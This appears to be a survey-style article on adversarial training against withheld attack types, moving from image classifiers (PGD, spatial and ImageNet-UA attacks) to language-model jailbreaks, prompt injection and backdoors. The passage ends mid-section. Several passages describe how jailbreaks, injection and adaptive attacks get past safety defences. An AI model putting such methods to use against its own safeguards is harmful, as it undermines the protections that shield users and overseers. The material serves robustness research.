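# Adversarial training against withheld attack types: attack-agnostic methods and their generalisation trade-offs

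## Adversarial training and what it means to withhold an attack type

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models harder to fool. Developers alter inputs, or a model's internal states, in ways that raise its error, and train the model to give the right answer anyway. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and now also apply it to language models. A model trained on one type of attack often stays weak against others, so some researchers withhold certain attack types from training and then test the model on them.

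Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to resist attacks that change pixel values slightly. It correctly labelled 86.8% of unaltered test images and 49.0% of images under the pixel attack, where an ordinary classifier scored zero. Under a spatial attack, which bends the picture slightly without changing its colours, accuracy fell to 4.8%. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs and a hundred classes, the corresponding accuracies were 81.7%, 55.7% and 4.6%.

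The spatial attack comes from *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018). It gives every pixel a small displacement and penalises neighbouring pixels for moving apart, so the image warps smoothly. Much cruder distortions also work. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) only rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels, trying 775 combinations per image. This cut the accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier trained against pixel changes from 98.65% to 1.20%. An ordinary digit classifier still scored 26.02%, so adversarial training had made the model more vulnerable to rotations and shifts combined. The shifts seem to be responsible. Against shifts alone, the adversarially trained classifier scored 34.13% and the ordinary one 89.80%, while against rotations alone they scored about the same, 72.03% and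 70.98%.

### Distances and threat models

Engstrom and colleagues define an adversarial example as an altered image that looks like the original but gets a different label from the classifier. "Looks like" has no precise definition, so researchers usually limit the distance between the two images' pixel values instead. This limit defines the threat model, which is the set of changes the defender assumes an attacker can make.

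Two distances are most often used to measure how much an attack changes an image. If four pixels with values 100, 150, 200 and 50, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, change to 108, 142, 200 and 55, the L∞ distance ("L-infinity") is the largest single change, here 8. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(64 + 64 + 0 + 25), or about 12.4. The two distances produce quite different threat models. Laidlaw and colleagues set limits on CIFAR-10 that amount to 8 for L∞ and 255 for L2. Changing one value by 60 breaks the L∞ limit but is well within the L2 limit. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8 meets the L∞ limit, but the L2 distance is then about 443, which is over the limit.

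Both distances can be large between an image and a slightly shifted copy of it. For example, a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 255, 255 is a sharp edge between black and white. Shifted one place to the right, it becomes 0, 0, 0, 255. A person would barely notice the difference, but one value has changed by 255, about thirty times the L∞ limit. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compared every CIFAR-10 test image with a slightly scaled, rotated and shifted copy, and found no pair close enough to fall within the limits of the usual distance-based threat models.

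The two kinds of robustness may also conflict. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) analyses a toy problem with one highly informative feature and many weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong feature can withstand small changes in value, but an attacker who moves features around can hide that feature among the rest. A classifier that ignores the strong feature withstands that attack but depends on the weak features, which small changes in value can overturn. The proof covers only the toy problem, but it suggests why more training of the same sort might not have fixed the classifiers above.

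### The training objective and projected gradient descent

The standard formulation is due to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, S the threat model, and L the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum finds the change δ in S that gives the current model the highest loss, and the outer minimum finds the parameters that make the average of this highest loss as small as possible. If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack within S can succeed, but the formula does not cover changes outside S.

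Finding the inner maximum exactly is out of reach for a neural network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random point near the image, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss. PGD uses only the sign, moves every pixel by α in that direction, and then applies the projection Π, which moves any value outside the limit back to the edge. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 and a limit of 8. Suppose a pixel started at 120 in the original image and is now at 127. If the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 129, and the projection lowers it to 128, the highest value allowed. If the gradient is negative, the step takes it to 125, and the projection leaves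 it there. After seven steps, the training procedure uses the altered image and its correct label to update the model's parameters in the ordinary way.

The resulting CIFAR-10 classifier scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step version of the attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training.

How well the training attack searches matters even within a single threat model. An older attack takes one large step in the direction of the gradient's sign. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with that attack at larger limits, the networks overfitted to its narrow range of altered images and had no resistance to PGD, although both attacks obeyed the same limit. PGD looked much safer to train on. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around an image, it kept reaching nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based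 attack would do much better. The field has largely accepted this. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), for example, still treats PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack for L∞ robustness.

The conjecture does not extend to rotations. Engstrom and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier by rotating and shifting its input images. Accuracy was 62.69% when they searched for the worst angles and shifts with gradients, but 2.80% when they tried every combination on a grid. A defender who knew to test rotations but used only gradient search would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

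Similar gaps appear outside vision. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares malware detectors trained against PGD with detectors trained against MalGuise, a tree-search attack. Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training on PGD gave no consistent protection against MalGuise.

### From pixels to prompts

With a language model, the attacker alters a prompt, and the behaviour to protect is often a refusal rather than a correct label. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes this as a failure of invariance, because the model stops refusing when the wording changes but the harmful intent does not. This is close to the image case, except that the altered input has to ask for the same thing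 as the original instead of looking the same. No simple distance measures whether two prompts ask for the same thing, since a role-play story wrapped around a request may add several hundred words without changing the intent.

Threat models for language models therefore tend to specify what the attacker knows and can access. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, assume an attacker who knows the model's full architecture and parameters but can act on the deployed model only through prompts. Many attack types fit this description. Some attackers write role-play scenarios by hand. PAIR uses a second language model to propose jailbreaks and revise them after each reply. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attaches a string to the request and uses the target model's gradients to choose replacement tokens (the word fragments a model reads) for that string. Other attacks put the request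 into a cipher or another language.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. A lower rate is better for the defender, whereas a higher value is better for robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs a classifier still labels correctly. A yes-or-no count of successes can overstate the harm, because a model may stop refusing and still produce nothing useful. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a graded score, which gives zero for a refusal and otherwise rates how convincing and how specific the reply is, each from 1 to 5. A vague reply rated 2 for convincingness and 1 for specificity scores 0.125 out of 1, whereas a yes-or-no count would record it as a full success.

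Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect the agent to another task. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) distinguishes injection, which aims to hijack the task, from jailbreaking, which targets the safety training. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) treats both as conflicts over whose instructions should take priority among the system, the developer, the user and the agent's tools. Researchers also use attack success rate to measure injections. In *CoDeL* (2026), a defence for agents let through 8.1% of injections from a suite that adapts to the defence it faces, compared with 18.9% for the strongest competing defence.

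A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when a particular trigger is present, perhaps an odd phrase. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) separates attacks on training data from attacks through the prompt. A backdoor planted with poisoned data combines the two, because the attacker first tampers with the data and later supplies the trigger in the prompt. A defender who does not know the trigger has no examples of it to train on, so the attack type is missing from the defender's training even if nobody chose to leave it out.

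### What developers withhold

A withheld attack is an attack type that appears in testing but not in training. Researchers use the term, and related ones such as "unseen" and "unforeseen", for quite different situations.

Most often, developers withhold a known attack type by leaving its examples out of training. In *ARMOR* (2025), developers removed three jailbreak strategies, including coded language and role-play, which together made up 20.7% of the strategy-based training examples, and retrained the model. On coded-language prompts, the retrained model scored 0.04 (lower is safer), compared with 0.0 for the version trained on such prompts and 0.38 for Qwen-2.5 without the defence. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) uses a similar test for detectors of faked images, dropping one attack at a time from a mixture. Such tests are easy to repeat and check, but they depend on where developers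 draw the boundary between attack types. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a defender only on attacks invented by an automated attacker that had no jailbreak templates, then tested it on five established attack families. They report that the attacker had found framings, such as fiction and assumed personas, that recur in several of those families, so some of the test content was not new to the defender.

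No laboratory can directly test a defence against an attack type that nobody has thought of yet, because any attack in a test suite is already known. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) define an unforeseen attack as one unknown to the defence's designer. They give the example of advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. To approximate unforeseen attacks, they invented four attacks, including adversarial fog and snow, and asked others not to train on the attacks in their test suite, which works only as long as people comply. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) object that the literature had never formally defined "unforeseen attack", and reserve the term for an attacker whose permitted changes include all those used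 in training and others besides.

Developers can go further and withhold every attack example, though the remaining training data may still contain a lot of information about the harm. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains a detector on plainly worded harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and tests it on six jailbreak methods. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) builds its detector from 800 malicious and 800 benign requests, including 200 benign requests chosen because they look malicious. Both are detectors rather than adversarially trained models, but they show how training data can cover what attackers ask for without including the jailbreak methods they use to get it.

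A still stricter approach is to leave all mention of the harm out of training. *Origin Is All You Need* comes close to this, with a defence that learns to suppress text from untrusted sources, whatever the text contains. Without any jailbreak-specific training, the defence reduced the success rate of jailbreaks placed in the untrusted channel to 0.00%, compared with 41.04% for one undefended model, Mistral-7B. The result is little evidence of how the defence would handle a jailbreak that a user types directly, since that text would arrive through a trusted channel. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its input, is another way to train without attack prompts.

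Training is called attack-agnostic when it uses neither examples nor descriptions of the attack types it should resist. The model may still have information about those attacks from elsewhere. Language models learn from public text, some of which very probably discusses jailbreaks, so a model can encounter role-play attacks there and then go through safety training that contains none. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, tests a related concern about test material leaking into training data. It reports an experiment in which two older models were fine-tuned directly on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. This helped, but the older models stayed well behind the newest ones, and the survey attributes most of the recent gains to better data and alignment training. Such leakage seems to explain some of the robustness but not most of it, though the experiment tested exposure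 to a benchmark's requests rather than to text about attack methods.

### Three kinds of generalisation

"Generalisation" in machine learning normally means doing well on inputs that were not in the training set. In adversarial training it can mean three different things: doing well on new ordinary inputs, which clean accuracy measures; on new inputs under the attack used in training; or on new types of attack.

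Dai and colleagues separate the last two with a short identity. Write S for the threat model used in training and T for the one the attacker actually uses. Let L̂ be the average loss on the training inputs and L the expected loss on new ones, each under the worst permitted change. Then

$$L_T - \hat{L}_S = (L_T - L_S) + (L_S - \hat{L}_S)$$

The first bracket is the increase in loss from facing a different attack, and the second is the increase from facing new inputs under the same attack. More training data of the same kind can reduce the second but not necessarily the first. If the loss is the error rate, the first bracket is about 44 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 classifier at the start of this section, whose accuracy falls from 49.0% under pixel changes to 4.8% under spatial ones. If the classifier had withstood the pixel attack on 60% of its training images, the second bracket would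 have been 11 points.

Robustness to the training attack, robustness to withheld attacks and clean accuracy can move in different directions. Kang and colleagues trained ImageNet-100 classifiers against L∞ attacks of increasing size. When the size limit rose from 8 to 32, a normalised score for robustness to L∞ attacks rose from 82.6 to 88.1. The average of the same score over six withheld attacks fell from 42.2 to 31.8, and clean accuracy fell from 79.8% to 70.8%.

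## How robustness to withheld attacks is measured

Testing a model against several withheld attacks gives one result for each image under each attack. Researchers summarise these results in one or two numbers, and the choice of summary can make the same model look fairly robust or almost defenceless. Generalisation here means robustness to new attack types, not accuracy on ordinary inputs.

In this invented example, a classifier trained only on small pixel changes is tested on ten images against three withheld attacks. A tick means that it still gives the right label.

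| Withheld attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Fog | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Recolouring | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 70% |
| All three | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 10% |

Unseen mean accuracy is the average accuracy over the withheld attacks, here 70%. Union accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every attack in the list. Only image 10 qualifies, so union accuracy is 10%. If the classifier had instead failed on images 1, 2 and 3 under all three attacks, its unseen mean accuracy would still be 70%, but its union accuracy would rise to 70%.

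In symbols, let c_ij be 1 if the model withstands attack j on image i and 0 otherwise, with n images and m attacks:

$$\text{unseen mean} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{union} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\, c_{ij}$$

Union accuracy suits cases where an attacker can try every attack on the list and needs only one to succeed, while the mean suits cases where each attacker has one method and all the methods are equally common. Adding an attack to the list can raise or lower the mean but can never raise union accuracy, so union accuracies from lists of different lengths are hard to compare.

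The gap can be as large in practice as in the invented table. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. They scored each classifier on each attack by dividing its accuracy by that of a model trained on that attack, then multiplying by 100. The best average score was 67.76, but no classifier scored above 3.30 on its worst attack. Union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on the worst attack, so none of the 16 could have had a union accuracy above 3.3%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

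The best model also differed between the two scores. A classifier trained on three pixel distances had the best average, and one trained on a perceptual distance had the best worst-case score. When Dai and colleagues trained a perceptual model for longer, its average score generally rose while its worst-case score fell. Their average is not strictly a mean over unseen attacks, because some models had trained on a few of the 180 attacks (8.84% for the classifier with the best average).

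### ImageNet-UA

The normalised scores at the end of the previous section come from the ImageNet-UA benchmark. In the 2019 version, Kang and colleagues used six test attacks. One limits the L1 distance, which is the total size of the changes in pixel values, and another, called elastic, warps the image. Of the four new attacks, three add fog, snowflakes or a patterned texture called Gabor noise, and the fourth alters the frequency values that JPEG compression stores in place of pixels. Each attack has adjustable settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and the attacker uses gradients to change them in ways that mislead the classifier. Fog or snow optimised this way does much more harm than random fog or snow.

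These attacks have no common unit of size, so there is no direct way to say how much fog is equivalent to changing every pixel by 8. Kang and colleagues therefore measured an attack's strength by how well a model can learn to resist it. They trained networks on attack A at a range of sizes and recorded the best accuracy any of them reached against A at size ε. They call this the adversarial training accuracy (ATA).

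To choose the sizes, they started from one that barely affected a network trained on the attack. They doubled it until accuracy fell below 25% or the images began to confuse people. From this range they kept the six sizes whose ATA values best matched those of the L∞ attack, which ran from 84.6% down to 12.9%. A model M then receives a score for each attack, called UAR:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

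Suppose a model's accuracies at the six sizes of the Gabor attack are 80%, 70%, 60%, 20%, 5% and 0%, which add up to 235. The ATA values for Gabor add up to 369.1, so the UAR is 63.7. The same six accuracies against fog would give a UAR of 52.3, because the ATA values for fog add up to 449.6. A network trained on fog still scores 64.7% at the largest size, compared with 14.6% for Gabor, so the sizes are only roughly matched across attacks, and dividing by the ATA total has to correct for the remaining difference.

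The overall score, mUAR, is the average UAR over the six attacks. According to OpenAI's *testing robustness*, a UAR near 100 means the model does about as well as one built with advance knowledge of the attack. Ordinary training gave an mUAR of 14.0, and the best result from training on a single distance was 50.7, with L2.

In a later version of the paper, with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author, Kang and colleagues enlarged the collection to nineteen attacks and moved from a hundred ImageNet classes to the full dataset. All nineteen have the same form:

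$$x_{\text{adv}} = A(x, \delta), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here δ is a set of hidden settings rather than a change to the pixels. In the "wood" attack, for example, δ controls a pattern of concentric rings laid over the image. PGD searches for the most damaging δ within the limit. In one comparison, accuracy was 74.1% after 1,000 random tries per image and 7.2% after gradient search. For rotations and shifts, gradient search was the weaker method, probably because these attacks have only three settings rather than thousands, few enough for a grid to cover.

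Eight of the attacks form the core of the benchmark: wood, glitch, JPEG, Gabor, kaleidoscope, pixel, elastic and snow. The new score, UA2, is simply the unseen mean accuracy over these eight, each at a fixed size ε_A:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A, f)$$

where f is the classifier. There are low, medium and high versions, and the medium one is the standard. UA2 does not divide by ATA, so a low accuracy on one attack may reflect a strong attack as well as a weak defence, and UA2 and mUAR figures are not comparable.

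Kang and colleagues checked that people could still recognise the attacked images. Human raters labelled 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones correctly. For the glitch attack, they labelled only 80.2% correctly and marked 16% as corrupted or ambiguous, so not all of a classifier's errors on that attack show a lack of robustness.

An ordinary ResNet-50 image network had a UA2 of 1.6%. ConvNeXt-V2, a newer network, reached 19.2% without adversarial training. It scored 39.1% on the elastic attack but 0.0% on JPEG, so its union accuracy over the eight attacks is also 0.0%.

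DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled images, had the highest UA2, 27.7%, but this score may be too high. The model scored 15.3% against L∞ changes of up to 4 found with PGD, but 0.0% against those found with a stronger search under the same limit. In the same comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight core attacks also use PGD, so a stronger search might lower DINOv2's UA2 too.

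### Withholding attack families from language models

For language models, harmful requests replace images, and families of jailbreaks or injections replace image attacks. Developers train a defence on some families and measure the attack success rate on the others. The average rate over the withheld families corresponds to unseen mean accuracy, and the share of requests for which no attack succeeds corresponds to union accuracy.

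A common test withholds each attack family in turn. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies it to a detector of prompts meant to extract an application's hidden instructions. Each round excluded one of four attack families from both the training data and the validation data, which developers use to choose settings. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the excluded family, with no false alarms. All four families are used for the same purpose, though, which may have made the task easier than detecting jailbreaks used for many kinds of harm.

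Withholding an attack family is different from withholding harmful requests, although papers often call both "unseen" or "held-out". Suppose developers train a model to refuse 800 harmful requests wrapped in role-play. They could test it on 200 new requests wrapped in the same kind of role-play, which would show whether its resistance to role-play extends to other subjects. Or they could test it on the original 800 requests, reworded to sound persuasive. That would be a withheld attack, but the model might pass by recognising requests it had already learned to refuse. Only a test that combines new requests with a new attack family prevents the model from passing by recognising either a familiar request or a familiar attack.

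In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors on twelve attack families. In the published data for one family, every prompt contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string attached to it, so a detector could catch them all by recognising that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a replacement set with 850 different requests and the original attack strings. They also tested the same requests without the strings for comparison.

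They also recommend reporting results separately for each attack family, at a stated false-alarm rate. A detector can score well overall and still miss most of one family, and it can catch more attacks simply by flagging more prompts. The manifold-trajectory detector from the previous section caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on one model, Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold on a curated collection, aiming to flag 5% of harmless prompts, but it flagged 23.6% of prompts from real users.

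### What makes a held-out test misleading

**Withheld attacks that resemble the training ones.** In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks that were missing from a defence's training and concluded that most jailbreaks reuse a common set of skills. Their dictionary of these skills could closely reconstruct unseen attacks. Defenders may therefore be able to train on the skills, but withheld attack families are also less new than they look.

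Three of the twelve attack families that Tehabsim and colleagues used are versions of the same persuasion attack, each with prompts written by a different language model. Withholding one version while training on the other two would be a weak test, so developers would do better to withhold all three together.

A model can seem to resist a withheld attack because the test used a weak version of it. Kang and colleagues describe a classifier trained on L2 perturbations that appeared to resist elastic warping at small sizes but failed at larger ones. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) also deliberately chose mismatched size ranges, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they did in the full results.

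Prompts have no ε to adjust, and jailbreak families differ widely in strength. In tests of undefended models, *AlcaTRAz* (2026) reports median harm scores of 10 for the strongest families and 4 or less for the weakest. The overall attack success rate therefore depends on the mix of families in the test set. Suppose a defence stops every attack from a weak family but lets through 60% from a strong one. The overall rate is 12% if 80 of 100 test prompts come from the weak family, and 48% if 80 come from the strong one.

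Developers can leave an attack out of training and still use it to decide when to stop training or which version of a model to keep, but then the attack is no longer withheld. *MultiRobustBench* rules this out by defining a "knowledge set", the attacks about which the developer may use any information, including for choosing between models. The later ImageNet-UA offers a practical alternative by letting developers tune their defences on the eleven attacks outside the core eight.

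Small samples can make measurements of robustness unreliable. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested a defence that rewords each prompt before the model sees it. On Mistral-7B, the defence raised the attack success rate from 50% to 60%, or from 10 to 12 successes on 20 prompts. They warn that this sample is too small to support a strong claim. If the true rate were 50%, a sample of 20 would give between 6 and 14 successes about 96% of the time.

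Using more prompts does not correct scoring errors. In Niloy and Rahaman's tests with 250 prompts per model, a rule that matched refusal phrases gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, while a language model judging the replies gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The rule matched only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals that contained curly apostrophes as successful attacks. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked the language model's judgements against human labels.

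### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Even a large and well-matched set of withheld prompts has another weakness if its prompts predate the defence, because a real attacker can study the defence, see what fails and try something else. An adaptive attacker reproduces this behaviour in a test.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using automated attacks and human participants to adapt the attacks to each defence. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two defences that rely on careful prompting let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark for AI agents, but over 95% of the adaptive ones. PIGuard, the most resistant filter tested,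 still let through 71%.

Three of the 12 defences involved training on adversarial examples, so their results are directly relevant to withheld attacks. Against MetaSecAlign, which targets prompt injection, attacks succeeded 2% of the time on the fixed benchmark and 96% of the time when they were adaptive. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against StruQ, another prompt injection defence, and Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not generalise to new ones. They note that PGD training, which searches for new attacks as the model learns, does make image classifiers more robust to the kind of attack it searches for.

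These figures show that successful attacks exist, but not how hard it would be for an ordinary attacker to find one. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers a great deal of computing power and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. They also kept each paper's own test tasks where they could, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. A low success rate on withheld fixed attacks can still be evidence that training carried over to those attacks, but it is poor evidence of robustness to an attacker who can adapt to the defence.

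Later work has found a smaller gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The success rate of the most successful attack on each defence, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B it rose by 11.5 percentage points. The fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks were tested only on a subset of 40 already known to be vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain some of the increase.

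Some researchers now report results only from adaptive tests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives figures only for attackers who know the defence they face, and identifies the one defence that was too expensive to test this way. The choice of test can also change which defence looks better. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), the ranking of two defences for the model GPT-OSS-20B reversed when adaptive attacks replaced fixed ones.

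## What training on known attack types gains and loses

Training on an attack usually gives good protection against that attack, so developers need a reason to leave one out. The usual argument has four steps:

1. Adversarial training rewards a model for whatever defeats the attacks it meets in training.
2. The easiest way to defeat those attacks may work only against them.
3. Real attackers also use other attacks.
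4. A training signal that is not tied to one attack type should therefore carry over better to new ones.

Generalisation here means robustness to new attack types, not accuracy on ordinary inputs. Models trained on known attacks are enough to test the first three steps. The fourth does not strictly follow from them, because a developer who accepts them could instead train on a longer list of attacks, and a training signal tied to no attack might be too weak to help against any. Testing the fourth step therefore requires evidence from methods that train on such a signal.

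### Solutions that fit only the training attack

The first premise follows from the training objective: a model gains nothing in training by resisting changes outside the threat model.

The second premise depends on what models learn in practice. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh examined a handwritten-digit classifier trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3, on a scale where the background is 0 and the brightest pixel is 1. Its first layer had learned filters that give no output until a pixel's value passes 0.3, so an attacker who stays within the limit cannot trigger them by brightening the background. Accuracy under L∞ attacks was 91.1%. L1 and L2 attackers can make larger changes to a few pixels. An L1 limit of 10 allows ten background pixels to go from 0 to 1, and an L2 limit of 2 allows four. Accuracy was 12.1% under L1 attacks and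 11.3% under L2 attacks, about the same as the 12.4% and 8.5% of a classifier trained without adversarial examples.

The filters also hide the weakness from some tests, a problem called gradient masking. Slightly brightening a pixel below the threshold has almost no effect on the loss, so PGD gets no information about which pixels to attack. The classifier scored 78.1% under L2 PGD but 14.0% under an L2 attack that does not use gradients.

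Training on one attack does not always produce a defence specific to that attack. A classifier trained on L2 PGD had 74.7% accuracy under that attack, lower than the L∞-trained classifier's score, so threshold filters would have helped it in training. It did not learn them, and its accuracy was still 71.8% when Tramèr and Boneh added other kinds of attack within the L2 limit.

The robustness a model learns can also be specific to how the training attack searches for perturbations. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on L1 PGD. Its accuracy was 69.1% under that attack but 7.9% under a wider set of L1 attacks with the same limit on perturbation size.

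### Where robustness transfers

In their study of transfer, Kang and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-100 against five attack types: L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic. They used six or seven sizes of each, for 32 attacks in all, and tested every network against every attack. The goal of each attack was to make the network give a wrong label, chosen at random from the 99 possible. The test attacks used more search steps than the training attacks, usually 50 instead of 10, so that the search would have time to finish.

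Elastic training transferred worst. Training on large elastic distortions generally raised accuracy against them but lowered it against all four other attack types. The pattern held over a range of sizes, so a poor choice of size does not explain it. Kang and colleagues were not confident that their search found the worst possible distortions, even with 30 training steps, so a stronger elastic attack might give a different result.

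L2 training transferred better than the more common L∞ training. Over five matched pairs of sizes, the L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate under L∞ attacks but more accurate under all the others. In the ImageNet-UA tests, Kang and colleagues found that L2 training substantially improved scores on every withheld attack except fog. Scores improved even for snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like small L2 changes. Training on a single known attack can therefore produce fairly general robustness, but the choice of attack matters a great deal.

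### Why some attack types conflict

Elastic training might have done harm because of some fault in the method, or because the attacks really conflict. Tramèr and Boneh prove that pixel changes and shifts conflict in their toy problem, the one with a single strong feature and many weak ones. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features arranged in a grid like pixels:

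$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\, 1/\alpha^2), \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$$

Here N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. If α = 2 and d = 200, the strong feature x₀ of a positive example has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Each weak feature has mean 0.14 and standard deviation 1, so it has the wrong sign about 44% of the time, but the sum of all 200 has the right sign about 98% of the time.

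The pixel attacker can change every feature by 2η, or about 0.28. That moves the average of each weak feature from 0.14 to −0.14, so the weak features look like those of a negative example. The strong feature still averages at least 0.72. The shift attacker can swap the strong feature into any of N positions but cannot change any values. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

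A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an error rate of at most 8% under the pixel attack. The shift attacker fools it almost every time by moving a weak feature with the wrong sign into the strong feature's place. A classifier that ignores those 49 positions and adds up the remaining 152 features has an error rate of at most 5% under shifts, but about 96% under the pixel attack.

The theorem states that no classifier f can escape this choice. If R is the error rate under the worst permitted change, then

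$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[R(f; S_\infty) + R(f; S_{\text{shift}})\right] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} - O(1/\sqrt{N})$$

The last term shrinks towards zero as N grows, so attackers with many positions to choose from can keep any classifier close to random guessing on average. For the numbers above, Tramèr and Boneh estimate by simulation that the average error is at least about 42.5%.

To see why, take a positive example after the pixel attack. Its strong feature points to +1 and its weak features point to −1. A shift attacker can make a negative example look almost the same by moving a weak feature that is near +1 into the strong feature's place. The two examples have opposite labels, but their features don't reliably distinguish them.

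With L1 attacks in place of shifts, the result is exact. In this version the strong feature is always +1 or −1, and an L1 change of 2 is enough to flip it. Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1, and let q be the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case. If one attacker flips the weak features and the other flips the strong one, the accuracies are

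$$\text{acc}_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q), \qquad \text{acc}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + q - p)$$

These always add up to 1. A classifier with 90% accuracy under one attack has 10% under the other.

The conflict is much milder on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the best separately trained classifiers scored 71.0% under L∞ attacks and 66.2% under L1 attacks. A single classifier trained on both scored 65.7% and 62.5%, about five and four points lower.

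### Training on several attack types at once

If the losses are this small, a developer might simply train on every known attack. There are three basic ways to do it. Random training picks one attack type for each batch of images. Average training runs every attack on each image and averages the losses. Worst-case training also runs every attack, but uses only the altered image with the highest loss:

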